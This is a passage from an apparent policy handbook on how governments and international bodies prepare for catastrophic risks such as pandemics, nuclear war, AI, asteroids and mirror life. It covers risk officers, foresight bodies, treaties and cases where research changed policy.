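The two agencies commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND (2024) covered six hazards and found that the overall risk had been growing and would probably continue to grow over the next decade:

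| Hazard | Main driver of the risk |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Human decisions |
| Severe pandemics | Nature and, increasingly, biotechnology |
| Rapid and severe climate change | Human activity |
| Artificial intelligence | Human activity, partly by making other dangers worse |
| Asteroid and comet impacts | Nature |
| Supervolcanoes | Nature |

Humanity's long survival also suggests that most of the danger is man-made. The assessment was useful mainly because a government department put all six hazards in one document, where Congress could compare them.

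The Act's timetable is a serious weakness. The first report was due within a year but was late, and later ones are due only every ten years. The Act was still in force in 2026, but on this schedule the next full assessment would not arrive until the 2030s. That may be fine for supervolcanoes, but it is far too slow for AI, given how badly forecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025.

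In March 2025 President Trump ordered a separate National Risk Register, due within 240 days, to measure natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure. The register is supposed to inform federal budget priorities, a link the 2022 Act lacks, but its focus on infrastructure could easily leave out the extreme cases the Act covers. The same order moved more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments, though no state can prepare for nuclear winter on its own.

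### A chief risk officer

A pandemic had been near the top of Britain's list of national risks for years before COVID-19, yet the country was still poorly prepared. Since a better list would not have been enough, several proposals aim to put someone in charge of preparing for the risks.

In the UK, one department leads on each risk. The government decided in 2025 to keep this arrangement, with the Cabinet Office in a central but supporting role. In the House of Lords debate on the *Government Resilience Action Plan*, a critic said that so many people share responsibility that nobody takes charge in a crisis. The government has since tried to address this problem. An update on its response to the Covid inquiry describes central plans that divide the work for each catastrophic risk between the Cabinet Office and the lead department (UK Government, 2025).

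The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued for a government chief risk officer and "three lines of defence", an arrangement common in banks. For a pandemic, it might look like this:

- **First line:** the health department owns the risk, writes the plan and buys the equipment.
- **Second line:** the chief risk officer sets common standards, challenges the department's estimates and warns the Cabinet if the plan is inadequate.
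- **Third line:** an independent auditor checks whether the first two are doing their jobs.

The second line should catch estimates like 100 deaths from a coronavirus. The officer would need to be senior enough to embarrass a department and have the right to see its data. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* recommended a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service grade, working for a Cabinet minister with no other responsibilities. It also recommended that the prime minister make an annual statement to Parliament on the subject.

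Having a chief risk officer does not always protect a bank. Lehman Brothers had a respected one, but moved her to another job in 2007, the year before it collapsed. A government would need rules that make it difficult to dismiss or ignore an officer who brings bad news. One option is to let the officer write directly to a parliamentary committee when a minister rejects a warning.

### An independent resilience body

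The third line could be a permanent body outside ministers' control. In a July 2026 House of Lords debate on the *Defence Readiness Bill*, a peer proposed one modelled on the UK's Climate Change Committee. The body would monitor the government's progress on national preparedness and report to Parliament every year.

The UK's Climate Change Committee is a good precedent. It costs a few million pounds a year and has no power to give orders, but ministers have a legal duty to respond to its reports. In May 2019 it advised the government to adopt a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made the target law the following month. There was also a lot of public pressure for this at the time, so the committee's advice was not the only cause.

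Emissions are also much easier to measure than resilience. An independent body would need a comparable measure, such as how many days the country could feed itself without imports, or the share of lessons from past exercises that departments had acted on. The Lords committee suggested using an existing standard, NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness, and asked the government to publish how well it meets them.

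Independence can also make a body easier to abolish. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, with the right to examine bills and ask for time to comment on them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint another, and it later abolished the post. A body that annoys legislators needs a fixed budget and some legal protection, though a majority can still vote to remove both.

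### A parliamentary committee on the future

Short political terms discourage ministers from preparing for rare disasters. Finland's parliament has tried to counter this with a 17-member Committee for the Future, which began as a temporary committee in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. The government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future once each electoral term, and the committee prepares the reply. The committee can also choose its own subjects and hold hearings.

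The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future doesn't normally deal with bills, so it has to influence laws by persuading members of other committees, which makes its effect very hard to trace. Finland's reputation for preparedness probably owes more to its National Emergency Supply Agency, which keeps stocks of essentials such as grain and fuel. When the Lords committee looked for something to copy from Finland, it chose the country's national defence course for senior leaders rather than the Committee for the Future.

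A House of Lords inquiry offers clearer evidence that a parliamentary inquiry can change a decision. A special committee on extreme risks reported in 2021, and the government then revised how it assesses risks, including by lengthening the assessment period for non-malicious risks to five years. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) credits the committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering with informing the review. In the same edition, the government published far more of its classified assessment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* counted 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020.

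A small country could get much of this benefit from a one-year inquiry, which needs no new law and only a few staff. But a permanent committee can check a few years later what happened to its recommendations.

### A foresight centre

Singapore has put its long-term thinking close to the people who make decisions. Its Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is in the Prime Minister's Office. It develops scenarios, looks for emerging issues and trains officials from other parts of the government. It has no authority over ministries, but it can get their attention because senior civil servants take part in its work.

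The centre's budget and most of its advice are not public, so it is hard to identify a decision that it changed. Singapore's experience with SARS in 2003 also gave its officials a strong reason to take such warnings seriously. A similar centre in another country might produce scenarios that don't influence decisions if it lacked the same place in government or if the country lacked that experience.

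Foresight is most useful for risks that no ministry is responsible for yet. Someone has to notice such a risk early and work out which ministry should deal with it. The centre of government should then hand it to that ministry, because a small team of generalists can't manage the risk.

### A technical institute for AI

The UK AI Security Institute addresses a different problem, which is that a government can't regulate or prepare for AI systems it doesn't understand. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in 2025. The institute is part of the government's technology department, has since received around £66 million a year, and employs researchers who could work at the leading AI companies.

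Its staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to get around their safeguards. The government set it up without any legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It has relied on agreements with companies, so a company could refuse to cooperate or give it too little time for testing.

Even so, there is direct evidence that the institute's work has changed companies' decisions about their own products. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the institute had found in their safeguards and explained how they had fixed them. It is much harder to show that the institute's tests have changed what ministers do. A government that wants test findings to matter should decide in advance what it will do if a model fails.

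Most countries can't afford an institute of this size. A smaller government could employ a few specialists who can interpret other institutes' results and apply them locally. For instance, they could check whether the country's power companies have protected themselves against attacks that a newly tested model makes easier.

### Why another office may not help

Governments often have too many bodies already. The Lords committee found dozens of British committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected, with "a great deal of overlap and duplication". A new office could become just another body to report to. It would also compete for experienced staff with the departments that have to do the preparation.

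A foresight unit may be ignored, especially if no department has to reply to it. Its members can write excellent scenarios for years without changing a budget, and officials can even point to the unit as proof that they take the long term seriously. The best safeguard is to require the responsible minister to respond to each recommendation within, say, three months, either by accepting it and setting a deadline for acting on it or by rejecting it and giving reasons.

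Organising agencies by hazard also makes sense in many cases. The people who track asteroids need telescopes, and those who track diseases need laboratories and access to medical records. Specialists know their own field's data and have working relationships with the people they would rely on in an emergency. If a central office took over their work, the country might lose more than it gained from better coordination.

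FEMA's history suggests that moving an agency into a larger department with other priorities can weaken it. In 2003 the United States moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, which concentrated on terrorism. Two years later FEMA responded very badly to Hurricane Katrina. Many critics blamed its loss of independence and experienced staff, though weak leadership also contributed. In 2006 Congress gave it back some of its autonomy.

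These objections apply more strongly to a large new agency than to a small central team with a few specific rights. Departments should keep their experts and budgets. The central team should compare risks, look for gaps between departments and check that plans work together. A country with no chief risk officer should probably create this team first, because a foresight centre or a committee will achieve little if nobody in government has to respond to it. An AI institute is the exception, because its testing skills don't exist elsewhere in government and take time to build.

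### What an official can do without new law

A middle-ranking official can't create any of these bodies but can often improve one department's plans. The UK Health Security Agency, for example, produces its own assessment of health emergencies. According to the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), this assessment uses reasonable worst-case scenarios over five years, like the national register, but is more detailed. Other agencies could assess their own hazards in the same way and add an extreme case.

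The easiest way to write an extreme scenario is to take an existing one and change an assumption until the current plan fails. An agriculture ministry with a plan for one bad harvest might write a scenario in which a volcanic eruption overseas ruins two harvests in a row and the main exporters stop selling grain. One page is enough for the scenario, a probability range and a note on how confident the experts are. Adding it as an annex to the existing plan avoids the need for approval from every department that contributes to the national assessment.

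The next step is to name a particular post as the owner, such as the director of food supply, because one person is easier to reach in an emergency than a committee. The owner should be able to say what decision they would have to make first, how soon, and under what legal authority. If two people think they are the owner, or nobody does, the official has found a problem worth taking to a minister.

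The Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set*, published on 26 November 2026, sets a common baseline for UK government departments that lead on national risks. British officials can use it to start this conversation by asking how a department would meet each expectation in the extreme scenario. That sounds much less eccentric than asking whether the department is ready for the end of civilisation.

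The next step is to run an exercise. Twelve people meeting for half a day would use six working days in total, plus perhaps two weeks of one person's time to prepare. For the failed harvests, the group should include someone from the finance ministry, someone from transport and a manager from a large supermarket chain. In Britain, nine retailers account for about 94.5 per cent of the food sold through supermarkets, according to the Lords committee, so a few companies would have much of the information the government needed.

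The organiser can reveal the scenario in stages. In the first month, prices rise and shoppers start to hoard. In the sixth, a neighbouring country asks for grain. In the fourteenth, the second harvest fails and the reserves are nearly empty. At each stage the group has to make a decision, such as whether to ration food, and say who would give the order. The organiser should note each time people assume that another department would act.

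An exercise is useful only if the government acts on its findings. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. By mid-2020, months into a real pandemic, they had fully carried out fewer than half of its 22 recommendations. It is better to finish with five fixes, each with a person responsible, a cost and a deadline, and to schedule a meeting six months later to check them. If a fix needs a new legal power, such as the authority to ration food, the official can give ministers a specific clause to consider and an example of what happens without it.

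## What has to be done between countries?

A government can store grain and rehearse emergencies on its own, but it needs agreements to inspect other countries' laboratories or limit their missiles. How well these agreements work depends largely on what happens if one country stays out.

### When one country's refusal matters

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five types according to whose effort determines the result (summarised in AI Impacts, 2016). The table gives an example of each type and the likely effect of one country refusing to take part.

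| Type | Example | If one country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Little changes if another capable country acts |
| Aggregate effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | The world loses that country's share of the cuts |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | The whole effort can fail |
| Mutual restraint | Not acquiring nuclear weapons | The danger rises, and rivals may follow |
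| Coordination | Using the same volcano alert levels | The system still works, but less well |

Preventing laboratory accidents that could start a pandemic is close to a weakest-link problem, because a virus that escapes in one country can spread to all the others. Suppose 189 careful countries each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of such an accident, and one careless country has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one accident is then 25.5 per cent. Halving the risk in all 189 careful countries would lower it to 18.1 per cent, but bringing the careless country up to their standard would lower it to 17.3 per cent. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safer laboratories elsewhere. If a government wants a biological weapon, money won't help, and other countries need a way to detect and deter its efforts.

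Preparing for a catastrophe depends much less on other countries than preventing one does. After a nuclear war, a food reserve helps the people who own it, whichever states fought.

### A patchwork of rules

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first published in 2020) maps the treaties, international organisations and expert networks that deal with eight kinds of hazard. Rhodes and Kemp found many rules on nuclear weapons and climate change, but few effective ways to enforce them. Solar geoengineering had no binding rules of its own, although one country could use it to change the planet's climate. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks, or was even responsible for monitoring them.

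The amount of international governance doesn't match the size of the risk. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates of one super-eruption about every 17,000 years and one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions. No global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, and countries don't share a system of alert levels. Governments may prefer to work on asteroids because they can hope to deflect one, whereas nobody can stop an eruption. That is a reason to spend less on preventing eruptions, but it doesn't explain the lack of common alert levels.

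The rules for vulnerabilities and underlying causes are weaker still. Countries have made about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, but Rhodes and Kemp found no overarching treaty on fresh water or on nitrogen and phosphorus pollution. The UN has a goal of reducing inequality but can't make countries pursue it. The main exception is the ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol protects effectively. Governments can fix many vulnerabilities at home, so not every gap needs a treaty.

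The mapping is most out of date on AI. It found no international law that directly covered the development of human-level AI, but the European Union has since passed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

The UN's documents are similarly uneven. In the search of its digital library described earlier, *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) found only 97 mentions of existential risks, 69 per cent of them about nuclear war. This suggests that diplomats rarely consider the worst cases of anything except nuclear war. It doesn't measure how hard the UN works on each danger, because the UN does a great deal on pandemics and climate change without describing them as threats to human survival.

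### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They must also ban these activities within their own territory. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war.

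The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs by purpose rather than by type, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban therefore already covers pathogens that nobody has designed yet, including any that AI might help create. But an inspector who found a tank of anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When Rhodes and Kemp compared it with the separate ban on chemical weapons, it had a support unit of three people, while the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff and a budget of around 70 million euros a year.

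### What follows from having no inspections

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Countries also make accusations that nobody can settle. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2005 the US State Department accused Russia of still having an offensive biological weapons programme and implied that Russia could be using permitted defence research as cover. The department makes a similar accusation against North Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

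China shows the difference that inspections make. It has declared that it once had a small chemical weapons programme, and more than 500 inspections have verified that the country dismantled it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. These inspections can't rule out a second chemical programme that China never declared. China also says it has never had an active biological weapons programme, but the United States disputes this and no inspectors can check.

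A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia was the first country to do this, in 2022, when it alleged violations by Ukraine and the United States. Sundaram and Mani report that the Council rejected its request for an investigation largely because Russia had too little evidence. But a complaint against Russia or another permanent member might fail even with strong evidence, because permanent members can veto an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons without the Council's approval, but not secret production.

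### Would inspections work?

Countries negotiated over a system of inspections from the 1990s until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

An invented example shows why catching cheats is hard. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are secretly working on weapons. Inspectors identify nine of them, but also wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the innocent ones, or about 200 laboratories. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about eight real cases and four false alarms. In practice the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since a defence laboratory that looks suspicious to one team may look suspicious to the next for the same innocent reasons.

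Inspections could therefore make cheating riskier even if they couldn't prove that every country complies. The ban has also had some success without them. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the current talks, notes that biological weapons are less widespread than many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Armies may also have little use for a weapon that could infect their own side, though that risk wouldn't necessarily deter a terrorist group.

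### The 2026 talks

Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally. But nothing is final until they agree on the whole document, which any member can block. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

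Trade is another obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others insist on the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon.

The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Even if the group succeeds completely, it would set up a scientific advisory body, a body to promote cooperation, and another working group to discuss verification, but not a team of inspectors. Some delegates have privately wondered whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice, partly because it has no article on peaceful cooperation for members to argue about.

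Countries that want more openness can act before there is a consensus. France, Germany and Morocco, among others, have invited foreign experts to examine how they carry out the convention. Such visits won't expose a country determined to cheat, but they let countries test what inspectors would need to see and which secrets the host could still protect.

### What the UN has done about extreme risks

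The UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, published a common set of hazard definitions in 2020. Their 2023 work on hazards that could escalate to an existential catastrophe built on those definitions. That work was a new direction for the disaster office, whose main international agreement, the Sendai Framework, concentrates on smaller disasters. The framework ends in 2030, so governments could use its replacement to ask every country to plan for at least one global catastrophe.

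In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which lists 56 promised actions but is not legally binding. The Secretary-General had proposed an "emergency platform" that would bring governments, companies and others together in a global crisis. Governments agreed only that he should consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks". The clearest result so far is on AI, where the UN has created the scientific panel and the regular intergovernmental dialogue that the Pact called for. World leaders are due to review the rest in 2028.

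### The pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO, at least half as donations. Negotiators were still working on the annex in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Once the annex is settled, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not part of this process.

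Until then, the world relies on the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. They require governments to tell the WHO about outbreaks that could spread across borders, and the WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare an international emergency. They don't guarantee poor countries any vaccines, so a government that reports an outbreak early may suffer travel bans and get little in return.

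### Nuclear arms after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, which left the two countries with no binding limit on these weapons for the first time in decades.

Verification had broken down well before that. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The two governments could still promise to respect the old limits, but each would find it hard to check that the other was complying. Satellite images show missile silos, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles that carry one warhead each and were designed to carry up to three, so in theory it could add 800 warheads without building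 new silos. A new agreement therefore needs inspections as well as limits, and restoring inspections may be a more realistic first step than negotiating deeper cuts.

### How the climate panel writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known model for giving governments scientific advice that they find hard to dismiss. It doesn't do its own research. Its authors, who are unpaid, assess what other scientists have published:

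1. **Outline.** Governments agree on the topics the report will cover.
2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's elected bureau of scientists then chooses among them for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and experience. For the sixth assessment, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
3. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to consider every comment. The 2021 report on physical science received about 78,000.
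4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all agree. The authors are in the room to make sure that the wording is consistent with the full report, which governments accept without editing each sentence.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for governments to reject the findings later, but it also lets them remove things they dislike. In one 2014 summary, they cut figures that compared the emissions of richer and poorer countries, although the figures stayed in the full report.

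The process is also slow, with about six or seven years between assessments, and it may neglect extremes. In 2022 Florian Jehn and colleagues searched the IPCC's reports for mentions of different levels of warming and found that attention had shifted towards 2°C or less. The Paris Agreement's targets partly explain this, since governments wanted to know how to meet them. But someone preparing for a catastrophe also needs to know what 4°C of warming would do.

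### Two scientific bodies on AI

AI changes too quickly for a six-year cycle, and there are now two international bodies that report more often:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park | A 2025 General Assembly resolution |
| Members | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints |
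| Subject | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses |
| Who has the final say | The writers | The panel |
| Reports | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | At least one a year |

Governments comment on the International AI Safety Report through an advisory panel but can't veto its text. The report suits an official who needs a technical summary of the risks. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the world, because almost every country had a vote on its members. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the appointments. The UN panel's remit also excludes AI in nuclear weapons systems, the top issue in the *One Earth* horizon scan.

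Countries have to discuss military AI elsewhere. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen that November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, although Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

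### Should one panel cover every catastrophe?

A single panel could study links that specialists miss. *How to save the world*, a policy handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, notes that a country might respond to a major biological attack with nuclear weapons. The panel could also compare risks using the same period and definition of harm, which would help governments set priorities. Nathan and Hyams's interviews with policymakers offer some support for treating these risks as one challenge. Kemp and Rhodes (2020) suggested that a UN-wide coordinating body could help where action on one risk makes another worse.

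However, the panel's remit would be hard to limit. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it would probably harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. By that standard, the panel would have to cover severe recessions as well as human extinction. It would also overlap with the IPCC, the AI panels and the UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war.

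Politics is a bigger problem. If governments had to approve the summary line by line, nuclear powers could block any estimate of the chance of nuclear war, and a dispute over that one sentence could delay the findings on volcanoes and pandemics. Separate panels would at least prevent a dispute over one risk from delaying the findings on others.

A small standing group of perhaps 20 scientists could read the existing assessments together, look for shared weaknesses and commission work on neglected hazards such as super-eruptions. The group should have the final say over its reports, and governments should have to reply to them. A good first subject would be how the world could feed itself after several years without normal harvests, because governments could use the answer without agreeing on which catastrophe is most likely to disrupt harvests.

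## When has research on these risks changed policy?

A scientific panel achieves little unless someone with money or authority acts on its findings. Research has most clearly led to action on asteroids. Over about forty years, the theory that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs led to a systematic search of the sky and a successful deflection test. Warnings about nuclear winter, mirror life and AI have also reached governments, with more mixed results.

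### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than usual. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid impact had caused the extinction. Astronomers took the idea seriously and knew they had found only a small share of the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit.

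Many of these astronomers already worked with NASA, so officials had no reason to see them as outsiders. In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and nobody noticed it until afterwards. Congress then asked NASA for two studies, one on finding asteroids faster and one on changing their orbits or destroying them.

NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, published in 1992, answered the first request. It proposed an international network of telescopes that could find up to a thousand near-Earth asteroids a month instead of a few. NASA expected the network to find nearly all the large ones in about 25 years rather than several centuries.

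Congress didn't pay for the network straight away. In 1994 astronomers saw dark marks as wide as the Earth where fragments of a comet had hit Jupiter. Four years later NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide within ten years. It met the goal slightly late, around 2010.

NASA fell far short of the next target. After its *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), Congress passed a law in 2005 telling the agency to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The law also required NASA to recommend a search programme and budget, but NASA replied in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* warned that the search might need one or more new observatories,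 which nobody built in time. Astronomers had found only about 40 per cent of these objects by 2020, and fewer than half by 2025. Existing telescopes had been good enough for most of the first search, but Congress set the second target without paying for the equipment to meet it.

Research on deflecting asteroids eventually led to a test in September 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, previously just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes. NASA's threshold for success was 73 seconds. One test can't show how an asteroid with a different structure would react. Deflection also works only with years of warning, so it depends on the search for asteroids, which is unfinished.

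The search for large asteroids is unfinished, but it has already greatly reduced the estimated risk. If an asteroid at least 1 kilometre wide hits the Earth every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact is 1 in 5,000 per century. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of these asteroids and none of those will hit in the next hundred years, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000. The search lowered the estimate without changing any asteroid's path, by showing that most of them will not hit this century. Research can't rule out most of the risk of nuclear war in this way.

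### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model of the smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war. It predicted that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. The model was crude because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land and left out the oceans, which store heat.

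Sagan was probably the best-known scientist in America, and he described the results in a Sunday newspaper magazine two months before the paper appeared. Soviet scientists ran their own model and reached similar conclusions, so leaders in Moscow did not have to rely on American research. The two sides had more than 50,000 warheads between them, and Sagan wanted them to cut their arsenals to a level too low to cause a nuclear winter, perhaps 500 to 2,000 warheads.

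Other scientists soon challenged the findings. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included the oceans and found much milder cooling, more like a nuclear autumn. Sagan lost further credibility on the subject in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so.

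Congress ordered the Pentagon to explain what nuclear winter meant for its policies. In 1985, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible, but argued that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which the Reagan administration already supported. Sagan had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same finding.

There is some evidence that research on nuclear winter influenced American and Soviet leaders. Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* in 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. But Gorbachev was looking back after many years and had other strong reasons to want disarmament,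 including a failing economy. The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote a book on the controversy, found little direct effect on American policy.

War plans are a better test than speeches of whether nuclear winter research changed policy, because a military that believed in nuclear winter would want to know how much its weapons would burn. The political scientist Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American planners had left fire damage out of their calculations for decades. Most likely, nuclear winter gave leaders who already wanted fewer weapons another argument for cutting them.

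Governments have recently asked scientists again to assess the effects of nuclear war. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, which Congress had ordered, found large uncertainties at each step, from how much a modern city would burn to how much soot would reach the stratosphere and stay there. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists on the subject, which is due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

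### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps, but scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory.

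In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in their *Science* paper *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

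The warning was more persuasive because some of the people behind it had wanted to create mirror cells. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended the idea to the US National Science Foundation. No immunologists or infectious-disease specialists attended. The foundation awarded two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, received some of this funding.

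Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used funding from Open Philanthropy to begin looking into the dangers. In February 2022 he described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked ecologists and immunologists he knew, and none could reassure him. From late 2023 a growing group of scientists tried to disprove that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant helped pay for their discussions.

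Adamala and colleagues asked funders not to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins for a cell. They also suggested monitoring sales of the components of mirror DNA. They opposed new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, so their proposals would have little effect on most chemists in the field.

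The scientists briefed the White House, the UN and the British and Singaporean governments, among others, so that the article would not take officials by surprise. Britain's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts less than six weeks after it came out. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of the meeting, records that the experts wanted an international agreement to monitor research on self-replicating mirror cells, but the notes are not government policy.

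Funders have done more than governments. The Sloan Foundation says it will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar policy in November 2025. According to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), the UK's main public research funder took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the scientists' main concerns, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines.

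No country appears to have passed a law against creating mirror life. In July 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommended that American officials start work on legislation and treaties. It argues that the usual approach of adjusting rules as a technology develops won't work, because there may be few warning signs before the first mirror organism exists. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published that November, still had to explain the basic science.

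According to BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, no research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. This is weak evidence that the warning against mirror life worked, since by most estimates building one would take another 10 to 30 years anyway. The warning had a clearer effect on some scientists who had planned to try but have given up.

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses, and notes that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality. The experts at the British meeting added that a mirror bacterium might be worse at causing disease because its molecules would not fit those of its host. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for experiments that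 study these questions without making mirror bacteria.

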